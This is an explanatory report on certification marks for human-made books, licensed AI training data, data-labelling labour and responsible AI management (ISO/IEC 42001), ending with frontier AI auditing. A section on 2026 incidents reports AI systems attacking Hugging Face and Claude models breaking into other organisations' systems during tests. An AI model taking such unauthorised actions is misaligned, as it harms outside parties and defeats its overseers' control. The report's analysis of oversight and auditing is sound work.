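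A book without a human-made mark usually has no statement about AI, so the most relevant comparison for the mark is between the first and last rows. The human label added about a third of a point, which was also not statistically distinguishable from zero. One reason may be that readers who saw no author line mostly assumed a person had written the story, judging by their guesses about time. If so, the mark confirms what readers already believe, and it will become more valuable as they stop believing it. Friedman's copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction through Amazon's subscription service, has apparently stopped believing it, and said she would value a signal that meant more than passing a captcha.

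Claude had written every story in the experiment, including those with a human name on them. Readers still gave the stories labeled as human the highest rating and guessed that they had taken two and a half hours to write. At least in stories of 200 words, human authorship appears to be a credence good, meaning that readers cannot verify it even after reading.

About 14% of all the people recruited couldn't say who the author was moments after reading the label, which is discouraging for a small logo on a copyright page. Ratings also may not predict purchases. Friedman knew of no study showing that certification makes a book sell better, and neither Sultana and colleagues nor Todasco and Cesare asked anyone to spend their own money. An equivalent of the supermarket experiment would be easy to design, since an online bookshop could show the mark to a random half of its visitors.

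### From readers to AI developers

For a human-made mark to affect an AI developer, readers have to prefer marked books, authors or publishers have to give up AI to get the mark, and the developer has to lose enough business to notice. The reader studies offer only thin evidence for the first step. The second has a selection problem. Rasenberger says the Guild created its mark because some members who did not use AI asked for a way to say so. Like the cooperative that met the standard before the label existed, those authors already qualified, so certifying them does not change how they write.

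The British scheme accepts books published since 2020, although ChatGPT was not released until late 2022. The American scheme accepts books from any year. An author who registers a novel from 2021 gets a true and perhaps useful label, but the label can't have influenced how the author wrote it. None of the schemes reports how many of its titles are old, or how many of its members used AI before they joined.

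The third step fails because the lost revenue would be too small. If all of the Guild's first 3,000 certified authors would otherwise have paid $20 a month for a chatbot and cancelled because of the mark, developers would lose a combined $720,000 a year, which is trivial for a large AI company. The true loss must be far smaller, since most of these authors probably weren't customers, and the rules allow those who were to keep a subscription for research.

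Such marks also set no rules for how a developer trains its models, including whether it gets writers' consent. A company could train on pirated novels and then sell its chatbot to certified authors as a research assistant. Some groups both certify writers and supply AI companies. Created by Humans, which launched in June 2024, offers authors a similar verification and sells licences to use their books for AI. The Authors Guild became its partner later that year. A public list of books by verified humans might even help developers find AI-free text to train on.

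The marks could have more effect through large deployers such as publishers, studios and platforms, where one decision covers many works. Quibble has built its business on being an "AI-free creative space", and Faber's stamp and the notice on *Heretic* are public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. But Quibble was founded in 2025 with that policy, so it had no earlier use of AI to give up. Nobody has published figures on how much AI Faber or the makers of *Heretic* would otherwise have used.

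The withdrawal of Falade's novel is the clearest case of a company in the book trade acting on suspicion of AI use, and no label was involved. Falade's agents acted on rumours within days, apparently to protect a reputation. King similarly found that boycotts influenced companies more through publicity than through sales. The case also suggests that publishers will avoid being caught with AI prose whether or not their customers look for a mark. This pressure discourages visible AI text but leaves publishers free to use AI in marketing, contracts or editing, where readers won't see it, and it also affects authors who haven't used AI.

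### Labelling AI content by law

A mark for human work puts the burden of proof on people who haven't changed how they work. One author quoted by Friedman also feared that shoppers who see the mark on some books may wonder whether a machine wrote the rest. The Authors Guild agrees that labelling AI-generated books would be better and has lobbied for it since 2023, but the United States has no general requirement to label them. Amazon asks people who publish through it to disclose AI content but doesn't pass this information on to shoppers, though the Guild has tried to persuade it to.

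The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some labelling compulsory. Companies that supply generative AI systems must mark their output in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must disclose them. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The labelling duty was about to come into force when authors' organisations from 27 countries met in Brussels in June 2026, and it was in effect by September, according to Dillon.

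The first of these duties applies directly to developers, which no human-made mark does. It also puts the burden on the party with the best evidence, since the developer knows when its system produces a text. Retyping or heavily editing the text can destroy the marking, but a certifier examining a finished manuscript has no such evidence to start with.

The European duty does not cover novels, because they are not written to inform the public about matters of public interest. A novelist who publishes a chatbot's prose therefore need not tell readers, even if the chatbot's supplier has to mark its output. This gap may be why Dillon found European writers' groups interested in joining the Human Authored schemes just as the law was arriving. The Society of Authors wants similar obligations for developers in Britain, and uses its mark partly to press the government for them.

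Compulsory labels also work less well for content made partly with AI. A research summary by AlgoSoc concludes that a generic "AI-generated" label is often not informative enough and can mislead people about how the content was made. It recommends labels that reflect the degree of AI involvement. Certifiers have already found this distinction difficult, in the Guild's case over the words "brainstorming" and "outlining".

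## Marks for fairly obtained training data

A human-made mark limits an author's use of AI, but not AI companies' use of the author's books. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that opened in January 2024, certifies the companies and their models instead. Its founder, the computer scientist Ed Newton-Rex, resigned from Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, because it trained on copyrighted work without permission. Stability AI maintained that this was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. According to Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, people then kept asking Newton-Rex which companies did get permission, and a certificate seemed the quickest way to show them.

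### What a developer has to show

Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, a developer may use training data only if it is one of the following:

- supplied for training under a contract with someone who holds the rights
- available under an open licence that suits the use
- in the public domain worldwide
- fully owned by the developer

The same rule covers outside models that the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic training data. Fairly Trained announced at its launch that a model relying on fair use can't qualify, so winning a fair use case in court would not earn a developer the mark.

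Applicants to Fairly Trained describe in writing what data they used, how they checked that their suppliers held the rights, and how they keep records. Nobody inspects their systems. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded Fairly Trained, told Scientific American that "a lot of this is trust-based right now", and thought this adequate because companies that train on unlicensed work are open about it. That was reasonable in early 2024, when few companies had a reason to lie, but if buyers began to insist on the mark, some developers would have a reason to hide a scraped dataset. Fairly Trained reviews each certificate yearly and expects companies to report any disqualifying change in their data between reviews.

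Fairly Trained charges a company with less than $100,000 in revenue $150 to apply and $500 a year once certified. A company with more than $10 million pays $500 to apply and $6,000 a year. Edelman, who studied the website privacy seals, suggested charging applicants the same whether they pass or fail, but Fairly Trained earns most of its fees from those that pass. Still, it has less reason than TRUSTe to be lenient, because its advisers and supporters include publishers and musicians whose work the mark is meant to protect.

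AI products often combine several models. An image generator may use one to interpret the prompt, another to compress pictures and a third to produce the new image, and the developer may have trained only one of them. Since July 2024, a company with only some of its models certified gets a different badge and must tell users which parts are not certified, according to Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*. This badge is harder to interpret than a chocolate bar's "33% certified cocoa" label, because users can't tell how much of the result depends on the uncertified parts.

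### The companies that joined

Fairly Trained announced nine certified companies at its launch, five more in March 2024 and two under the July rule. Its undated public list has 13 names. Eleven make music or soundscapes, including a virtual metal band called Frostbite Orckings. The other two are Voicemod, which alters people's voices, and KL3M, a language model for businesses. The list includes no leading developer of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

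All 13 companies on the list had joined by March 2024. The two companies from July, Jen and Kits AI, are missing, perhaps because they hold the separate badge or because the list predates their certificates. Bria, the only image generator among the first nine, is also missing, without explanation. Even if all 13 paid the top rate, their annual fees would total $78,000, too little for many inspections of training data.

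Music probably dominates the certifications because a few companies control large catalogues and a small developer can record any music it lacks. Frostbite Orckings trained its model on its own team's material, and Rightsify, another certified company, is a music licensing business. Training a language model takes text from far more owners.

The mark seems to have changed very little about how these companies obtained data. The first nine were certified on launch day, so they must have licensed their data before the mark existed. KL3M was certified two months later, probably too soon for its developer to have assembled the data in response. Jen's chief executive said that ethical training had been the company's top priority in designing its models. In Fairly Trained's announcements, no company mentions replacing data or retraining a model to qualify.

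This is the same selection problem as with the coffee cooperative that already met the standard. Newton-Rex more or less intended it, since he wanted to point buyers to companies that already got permission. The mark could still change practice later if buyers favoured certified models. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild argued in Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* that it gives developers an incentive to license the data they train on. But the endorsements in these announcements come from publishers, music companies, performers and writers, and the announcements quote no customer who chose a model because of the mark.

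### Training on permitted text

The cost of certification depends mostly on how a developer obtained its training data. A developer that already licenses all its data pays only the fee, while one that trained on scraped text has to train a new model, which might be worse. In early 2024 Newton-Rex knew of no language model that could qualify, though KL3M qualified soon after.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and concluded that developers can train capable language models on such text alone. Researchers can also share this text freely, whereas copyright complaints led to the removal of an earlier open dataset, the Pile.

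*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared datasets by training models of the same size on each and testing them on 11 tasks. Two of the three openly licensed datasets, one of them drawn from the Common Pile, did worse than every leading dataset of mixed or unspecified licence, however large the model and however long the training. The third, MixtureVitae, came close to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value. The scores below are for models with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns:

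| Task | MixtureVitae | FineWeb-Edu | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average of the other nine tasks | 0.59 | 0.64 | varies |

The two models' average scores over all 11 tasks are almost equal, at about 0.56 and 0.57. But the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was barely better than guessing on the first two tasks, where training on text that resembles instructions and answers helps. A developer using scraped text could add such material too. On the other nine tasks, the model trained on permitted text did somewhat worse.

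Developers often generate instruction-like text with another AI model, and under Fairly Trained's rule that model must also meet the standard. A developer that wanted the certificate might therefore find it harder to score well than one that merely avoided scraping. The models tested are also tiny compared with commercial ones, so the results don't show how large the gap would be for a developer such as OpenAI.

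### Lawsuits and licensing deals

The music generator Suno did replace its training data after record companies sued it for training on their recordings. Warner Music settled in November 2025 on terms that required Suno to launch licensed models and retire its existing ones (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Suno launched v6 in September 2026 and began retiring the old models. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told reporters that the company had trained v6 from scratch on different data. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that this data included licensed material from Warner, BMG and Believe and information on which songs users preferred, but nothing from Universal or Sony, which are still suing.

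Suno has not said which catalogues it used to train v6 or how much of each, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would meet Fairly Trained's standard. Universal publicly supported Fairly Trained in January 2024 and was suing Suno by June. The lawsuit led Suno to admit, in a court filing on 1 September 2026, that it had taken audio from YouTube to train its older models. Fairly Trained can ask applicants what data they used but, unlike a court, can't compel them to answer.

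Anthropic's settlement with authors was much larger, but it gives developers less reason to ask permission. In June 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library was not. Potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Authors and publishers receive about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, and had claimed about 91% of the books by the time of the approval, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Some had opted out and are suing separately.

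The settlement makes pirated copies expensive. But by that judge's reasoning, a developer could apparently buy one copy of each book and train on it without asking the author. That is better than piracy but would not meet Fairly Trained's standard.

Later rulings have not settled whether developers need permission. On 29 September 2026 an American appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used the publisher Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build a competing legal research tool. It was the first American appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had copied the summaries to compete with the company that wrote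 them. The law is less clear for chatbots trained on novels.

Courts elsewhere are also divided, according to *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026). An Indian case treated training as fair dealing, the local counterpart of fair use. A British court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it doesn't store the pictures it learned from, while a German court found that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by storing and reproducing song lyrics.

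Developers have signed many licences in the meantime, and *AI Licensing* (2025), by the rights-holders' group Copyright Alliance, has a running list of them, last updated in October 2026. Lawsuits are a more plausible cause of these deals than Fairly Trained. Copyright owners had filed over 100 cases against AI companies by June 2026 (Kupferschmid, 2026, *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*). But the size of the lawsuits' effect is unknown outside cases like Suno's, where the settlement required the company to retire its old models. Companies also sign for commercial reasons, and Brody said it was wrong to think of Suno's partnerships mainly as a way to acquire data. A developer that licenses one archive may also still rely on fair use for everything else.

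The outcome of the lawsuits will affect the mark's value. If courts require licences, the mark will mostly show that a company obeys the law. If they allow unlicensed training, it will show that a company does more than the law requires, but certified developers will have to compete with rivals that pay nothing for most of their data.

### Whose consent counts

Fairly Trained accepts a licence from a record label or picture library as consent. Critics object that the musicians or photographers may never have been asked. Fairly Trained replies that creators disagree about what consent should require, that the certificate isn't meant to end the debate, and that licensing is still clearly better than scraping. It says the standard doesn't require payment or credit because rights-holders can demand whatever terms they want once developers need their permission.

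The reply is sound for creators who own their rights or whose contracts give them a share of the income, but weaker for others. Under Suno's deals, for example, labels get paid from the launch of v6, while artists must wait for a product that doesn't exist yet, according to Constantin. Believe lets its artists choose whether to take part in Suno's new products. On its home page, Fairly Trained urges companies to get certified if they think human creators should have a say, but its standard guarantees a say only to whoever holds the rights.

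Consumers are also unlikely to see the mark. A shopper can find a human-made mark on the book itself, but someone listening to a song has no reason to know that it was made with a certified generator. Fairly Trained aims its badge at companies as well as consumers, and companies that buy AI models are the more promising audience, as manufacturers are for palm oil marks. A business worried about copyright suits might prefer a certified model whatever its customers think.

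### How Fairwork scores data-labelling companies

People also have to sort, label and check training data, often in countries with low wages. Fairly Trained's standard doesn't cover this labour, so a developer that licenses every work it uses could meet the standard and still buy labels from a company that mistreats its staff. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the Berlin Social Science Centre, rates these employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Its ratings directly cover the treatment of hired workers, the group that gained nothing measurable from fair trade coffee.

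Fairwork awards a company up to two points under each heading, and the company must earn the first to be eligible for the second. Under pay, for example, the first point requires the minimum wage and the second a living wage. Researchers read public documents, question managers and interview workers in confidence. Outside reviewers score the evidence separately, and the company may then submit more. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked proof that the company met the standard.

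Sama, a labelling company with over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda, invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023. Sama at first earned no points, but its score rose to five after it provided more evidence and made 24 changes or promises (Fairwork, 2025). Two years later it scored three. Fairwork (2025) gave four points to a site in the Philippines run by Appen, a larger data company.

| | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2025 | Appen, 2025 |
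|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 |

In 2023 Fairwork scored Sama partly on promises, but in 2025 it counted only promises that had led to concrete improvements. The fall in Sama's score therefore does not mean that its workers were worse off in 2025. Fairwork could not confirm seven of the original 24 promises. For instance, Sama had not made one-year contracts the default, although it now matched contracts to project length.

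Sama also lost its 2023 point for the living wage after the second assessment found that the company had calculated the wage without counting food for workers' dependants.

### What changed at Sama and Appen

Fairwork can trace some changes to its own questions, but the evidence on Fairly Trained does not support a similar claim. Workers told the researchers that meetings, wellness sessions and corrections to earlier tasks could fall outside paid hours. Fairwork raised this with Sama, which rewrote its overtime policy to count them as working time. Sama also raised its minimum monthly pay in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings, or about 2%, and in Uganda by about 4 to 5%. One worker said a recent rise had not kept up with the cost of living. Fairwork lists 22 changes or commitments in the second round.

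Fairwork accepted Sama's new overtime policy, and its notice of the policy to staff, as enough for the minimum wage point. Neither shows that workers were then paid for the extra hours. Sama also formally guarantees the right to join a union, but workers told Fairwork they feared losing their jobs if they raised concerns.

Sama refused to let the researchers visit its sites or survey all its staff, so they recruited 32 workers through unions, other organisations and social media. People with grievances were probably more likely to come forward. Appen allowed a site visit and a survey, which drew 129 valid responses from about 1,400 workers, and the researchers interviewed 14 of them.

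Appen made 15 changes during Fairwork's assessment. It gave content moderators, who review disturbing material, ten extra days of paid leave a year, stopped using screen-monitoring software on remote workers, and deleted a clause about collecting data on trade union membership. But the survey closed in February 2025, before Appen ended the monitoring in March and started online mental health check-ins in June, so it could not show whether workers noticed either change. Fairwork relied heavily on management documents as evidence of the later changes.

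Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway. Sama had faced lawsuits and organising by content moderators, which might have led it to revise its policies without Fairwork's visit. Companies that agree to an assessment may also be the most willing to improve. Appen's score covers only its site in the Philippines, although the company claims a worldwide workforce of over one million freelancers. Only four of the 16 online work platforms that Fairwork rated in 2025 could show that workers consistently earned the local minimum wage after costs, according to Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing*.

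### Certifying the companies that buy the labels

Ratings of suppliers leave out their customers, even though the prices customers pay and the deadlines they set limit what suppliers can offer workers. Sama's clients have included Meta and Microsoft, and Appen's include Amazon and Nvidia. Fairwork has therefore launched a certificate for the lead companies in AI supply chains. These companies would write Fairwork's standards into their contracts with suppliers. Anti-sweatshop campaigners similarly pressed Nike to take responsibility for the factories that made its shoes.

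Fairwork's certification scheme has two levels. A company earns "Fairwork Onboard" while Fairwork is still mapping the company's suppliers and identifying risks. It earns "Fairwork Endorsed" only after follow-up audits, one to two years later, confirm lasting improvements. The first badge could therefore go to a company whose suppliers have not yet changed anything, and a buyer who recognises only the Fairwork name may not know that the two badges differ.

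## Certificates for responsible AI companies

Fairwork's badges cover only a developer's dealings with the companies that label its data. A certificate for responsible development would have to cover much more, such as how the developer tests its models, who can stop a release, and what staff do after an accident. The closest existing certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Unlike Fairly Trained's mark, it has attracted leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's cloud business.

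### What a certificate could cover

A scheme can certify a product, a person, a company or one of its processes. Cihon and colleagues reviewed seven AI schemes and proposals in 2021, and few had made much progress. Malta's government had offered to certify AI systems since the summer of 2020 but had received no applications. Over 500,000 people had signed up for Elements of AI, a Finnish civics course, but its certificate shows only that someone has learned the basics. When he was Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel had proposed a "Turing Certification" for AI companies and low-risk systems, but nobody had put it into practice.

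Buyers would probably most like a certificate for the model itself, but that is the hardest kind to provide. In 2021, methods for testing a model's fairness, safety and security were immature, and any fixed test would soon have been out of date. Cihon and colleagues therefore recommended criteria that stay useful as the technology changes, such as whether a company trains its developers in ethics. Auditors also have long experience of examining companies. The researchers thought a company's certificate would probably match its practices, but they were less confident that it would bring the intended benefits.

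### Inside an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

None of the seven schemes certified a company's management processes, and ISO/IEC 42001 filled that gap in December 2023. Its authors, ISO and the IEC, are standards organisations based in Geneva. They do not inspect companies or award certificates, as CEPA, a policy institute, explained in an August 2026 overview. Private firms do the audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* and CEPA describe the main steps:

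1. The company decides which AI systems the certificate will cover, and whether it produces, provides or merely uses them.
2. It sets up a management system, which means assigning responsibility, assessing risks, documenting decisions, monitoring performance and responding to problems.
3. In the first stage of the audit, the certifier reviews the documents and the design of the system.
4. In the second stage, the certifier checks whether the system works in practice.
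5. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot may comply with up to 2% of requests for help in breaking into computers. An ISO 42001 auditor would ask who made that decision, what risk assessment supported it, whether anyone tracks the actual rate, and what the company did when the rate rose. The standard does not set the figure, so a rival that tolerated 10% could also pass. Organic certification, by contrast, requires farmers to give up specific chemicals. Linford & Co's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*, which advertises the firm's audits, states that a certificate does not endorse any AI system, model or vendor.

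The standard has an annex of 38 controls specific to AI, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, and leaves technical security to another standard, ISO 27001. A company could therefore hold the AI certificate without an auditor testing its defences against hackers, though OpenAI holds both certificates.

Companies pay the firms that certify them, as TRUSTe's members did. But only regulators oversaw TRUSTe, and only occasionally, while national accreditation bodies supervise ISO certifiers. Schellman, which certified Anthropic, was the first certifier to get American accreditation for this standard. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers' competence and impartiality, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). It was published after Anthropic was certified.

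### The developers that hold it

CEPA names Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders, but their certificates cover different things. IBM's covers the management of its Granite language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. Microsoft's covers a security assistant and a service through which it sells access to many models, including OpenAI's, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Microsoft's certificate presumably covers how it offers those models, since it does not control how OpenAI trains its own. OpenAI's management system covers its consumer and business products and models, according to its *Security & privacy* page. A buyer who sees only the badge can't tell whether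 the certificate covers one product or the whole company.

There is little sign that developers changed anything to qualify. Anthropic (2025) said in January 2025 that its certificate "builds on our existing work", and listed a safety policy, a training method and research that it already had. OpenAI describes what its certificate covers but mentions no changes it made to get it. The closest claim to a change in practice comes from Synthesia, a London AI video company. Its spokesman Alexandru Voica told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing AI risks, data security and privacy, but this is vague and Synthesia is an interested party.

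These companies probably joined the ISO/IEC 42001 scheme and not Fairly Trained's because its requirements were easier to meet. ISO/IEC 42001 requires documents, procedures and an auditor, and a large developer already has most of the procedures. Fairly Trained's scheme could have required the companies to train new models.

The certificate might still stop companies from weakening their procedures later. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team. A company with a yearly audit would at least have to show that somebody had taken over the work. Nobody has measured whether certification has this effect, and outsiders would struggle to. According to Anthropic's announcement, its website carries the certificate and an overview of the standard, but the announcement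 does not mention the auditor's findings. The palm oil Roundtable, by contrast, publishes its audit reports.

### The argument for certifying results

In their July 2026 paper for the Digital Trust Council, Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish responsible AI, which concerns internal process, from trustworthy AI, which concerns results that an independent party can verify. They apply the usual argument for labels to AI companies, and add that publishing more information is no substitute for a certificate, because a company that documents its model's weaknesses helps plaintiffs and competitors, while a company that keeps quiet does not. A certifier could examine the evidence privately and publish only the verdict.

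The researchers compared ten existing instruments, from United Nations guidance to companies' own software tools. These are some of their ratings:

| Instrument | Real-world impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
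| Companies' own tools | Partial | None | None |

IEEE CertifAIEd is a certificate from an engineering association. The Digital Trust Label is a Swiss mark for digital services, awarded only after an outside audit, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. None of the ten combines basic rules, verified evidence of good results and a signal that buyers can use.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the "none" for ISO/IEC 42001's market signal is debatable, since CEPA calls the certificate AI's first global trust mark. The certificate does provide some signal, because corporate buyers can use it to rule out vendors without one. But it has no grades, and so many large developers hold it that it can't help anyone choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

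The researchers propose a tiered certificate, like the LEED ratings for green buildings. Companies could reach the lowest tier with evidence they already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence that a system benefits people. This would be feasible for a system with one job, such as a tool that helps a hospital read scans, because the hospital could compare patients' results with and without it. It would be much harder for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. Economists needed fifteen years of records to estimate the effect of fair trade on Costa Rican mills, and a certifier would have to make a similar estimate for every model before it became obsolete. The researchers acknowledge that no mature measures of benefit exist.

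They don't endorse any particular scheme, and they want a certifier with no ties to the AI industry. But one of them works for the Digital Trust Council, which would be an obvious candidate to run such a scheme and so has a reason to find the existing schemes inadequate.

### Whether AI labels change trust

The researchers acknowledge the most practical objection, that buyers may not care. Experiments on labels for AI systems give mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay et al., 2025) summarizes one experiment in which a trust label increased users' trust and another, by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. Wischnewski, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, suggested that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for very trustworthy or very untrustworthy ones.

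The idea is plausible. Suppose people use a system once their trust in it reaches 6 out of 10, and a label adds one point. The label changes the decision only of people whose trust was between 5 and 6, since the others would have stayed away or used the system anyway. But the idea is an after-the-fact explanation of a result that showed no effect, so it needs its own test.

Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people about prototype labels that showed a model's accuracy, speed and energy use. The interviewees liked how quickly they could understand the labels, and one compared them to the labels on washing machines, "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was, but they disagreed about whether developers could label their own models.

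The study is weak evidence about ordinary customers. The participants had answered a public call about AI labels, 11 of the 16 had built AI models, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers. They were interviewed and never had to choose a product, whereas customers in the supermarket experiment with fair trade coffee spent their own money. The labels covered performance and energy use, so reactions to them may not carry over to a claim about safety, which users can't check for themselves.

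### Who asks for certificates

Few consumers have heard of ISO/IEC 42001, but that matters less if business customers ask for it, as manufacturers do for certified palm oil. CEPA explains that the certificate reassures "nervous corporate customers" that an outsider has examined the company. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2, a standard for auditing how securely a service company handles its customers' data, became almost compulsory without any law once business buyers began to require it from their suppliers.

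ISO/IEC 42001 has probably not reached that point. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed which of its enterprise products met SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy, but had no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have left it out because its certificate covers a company's management system and not individual products, or because customers ask mostly about their own data. A bank that buys a chatbot, for example, has more interest in keeping its files secret than in how the developer handles risks to everyone else.

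Investors might also want certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. These results suggest demand for outside assessments, but the survey measured opinions, not what investors had paid for.

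Insurers have a stronger reason to care about accuracy than certifiers do, because they pay when something goes wrong. Making certifiers liable, as Edelman suggested for privacy seals, would give them a similar reason. But insurers worry only about harm that their policies cover. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover. They also want public buyers to demand audits, especially in health and defence. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot in which independent organisations will check whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives.

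### The incidents of 2026

CEPA's August 2026 overview listed OpenAI and Anthropic as certified. That summer the public learned that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

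An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would probably not have detected any of these incidents as they happened, because auditors come once a year to look at procedures and records and don't watch models run. They might have found an incident afterwards in the company's files. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing the finished model would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for a living and was seeking deeper access to developers when it wrote this, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

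It is harder to judge whether the certificate helps prevent accidents. Somebody at Anthropic or its suppliers should have confirmed that the test systems had no route to the internet, and a management system is meant to make sure that people do such checks. Anthropic had held its certificate for about a year and a half by then. The certificate did not ensure this check, though it may have prevented other accidents that nobody knows about.

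A certifier could respond to an incident with a special audit, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), an independent guide to the standard. The certifier seems unlikely to withdraw the certificate, though, because the standard requires companies to respond to problems and does not guarantee that none will occur. A company that investigates an incident, fixes the cause and records what it did can argue that its management system worked.

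This leniency makes sense, because withdrawing certificates after every disclosed accident would give developers a reason to disclose fewer of them. But outsiders can't tell whether a certifier is being patient or neglectful, as with TRUSTe's handling of complaints. A certifier could avoid both problems by publishing what its special audit found and what the company had to change, while letting the company keep its certificate if it complied.

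### Audits with inside access

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a much stricter check, which they call frontier AI auditing. Independent experts would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, including the inner workings of its models, its training processes, its use of computing power and its staff. They would verify the company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

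Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review as one of the first audits at this level. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced.

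The proposal addresses two weaknesses of the ISO certificate, its coverage and its timing. A company may run its public chatbot carefully while using a riskier model internally, so an accurate audit of the chatbot can give the wrong impression of the company. Frontier auditors would therefore examine models that only staff use. They would also state the assumptions behind their findings. The findings would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, and a serious incident would trigger a new review. Under these rules, the attack on Hugging Face would have led to a fresh audit. It is less certain that the audits would have prevented the attack, since auditors would have needed to examine the right model at the right stage.

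Many of the proposal's supporters would gain work from it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI accepts free use of AI models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models, and of an AI insurance business. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because few people outside such organisations know enough to design an audit. Brundage and his co-authors suggest an official body to supervise auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

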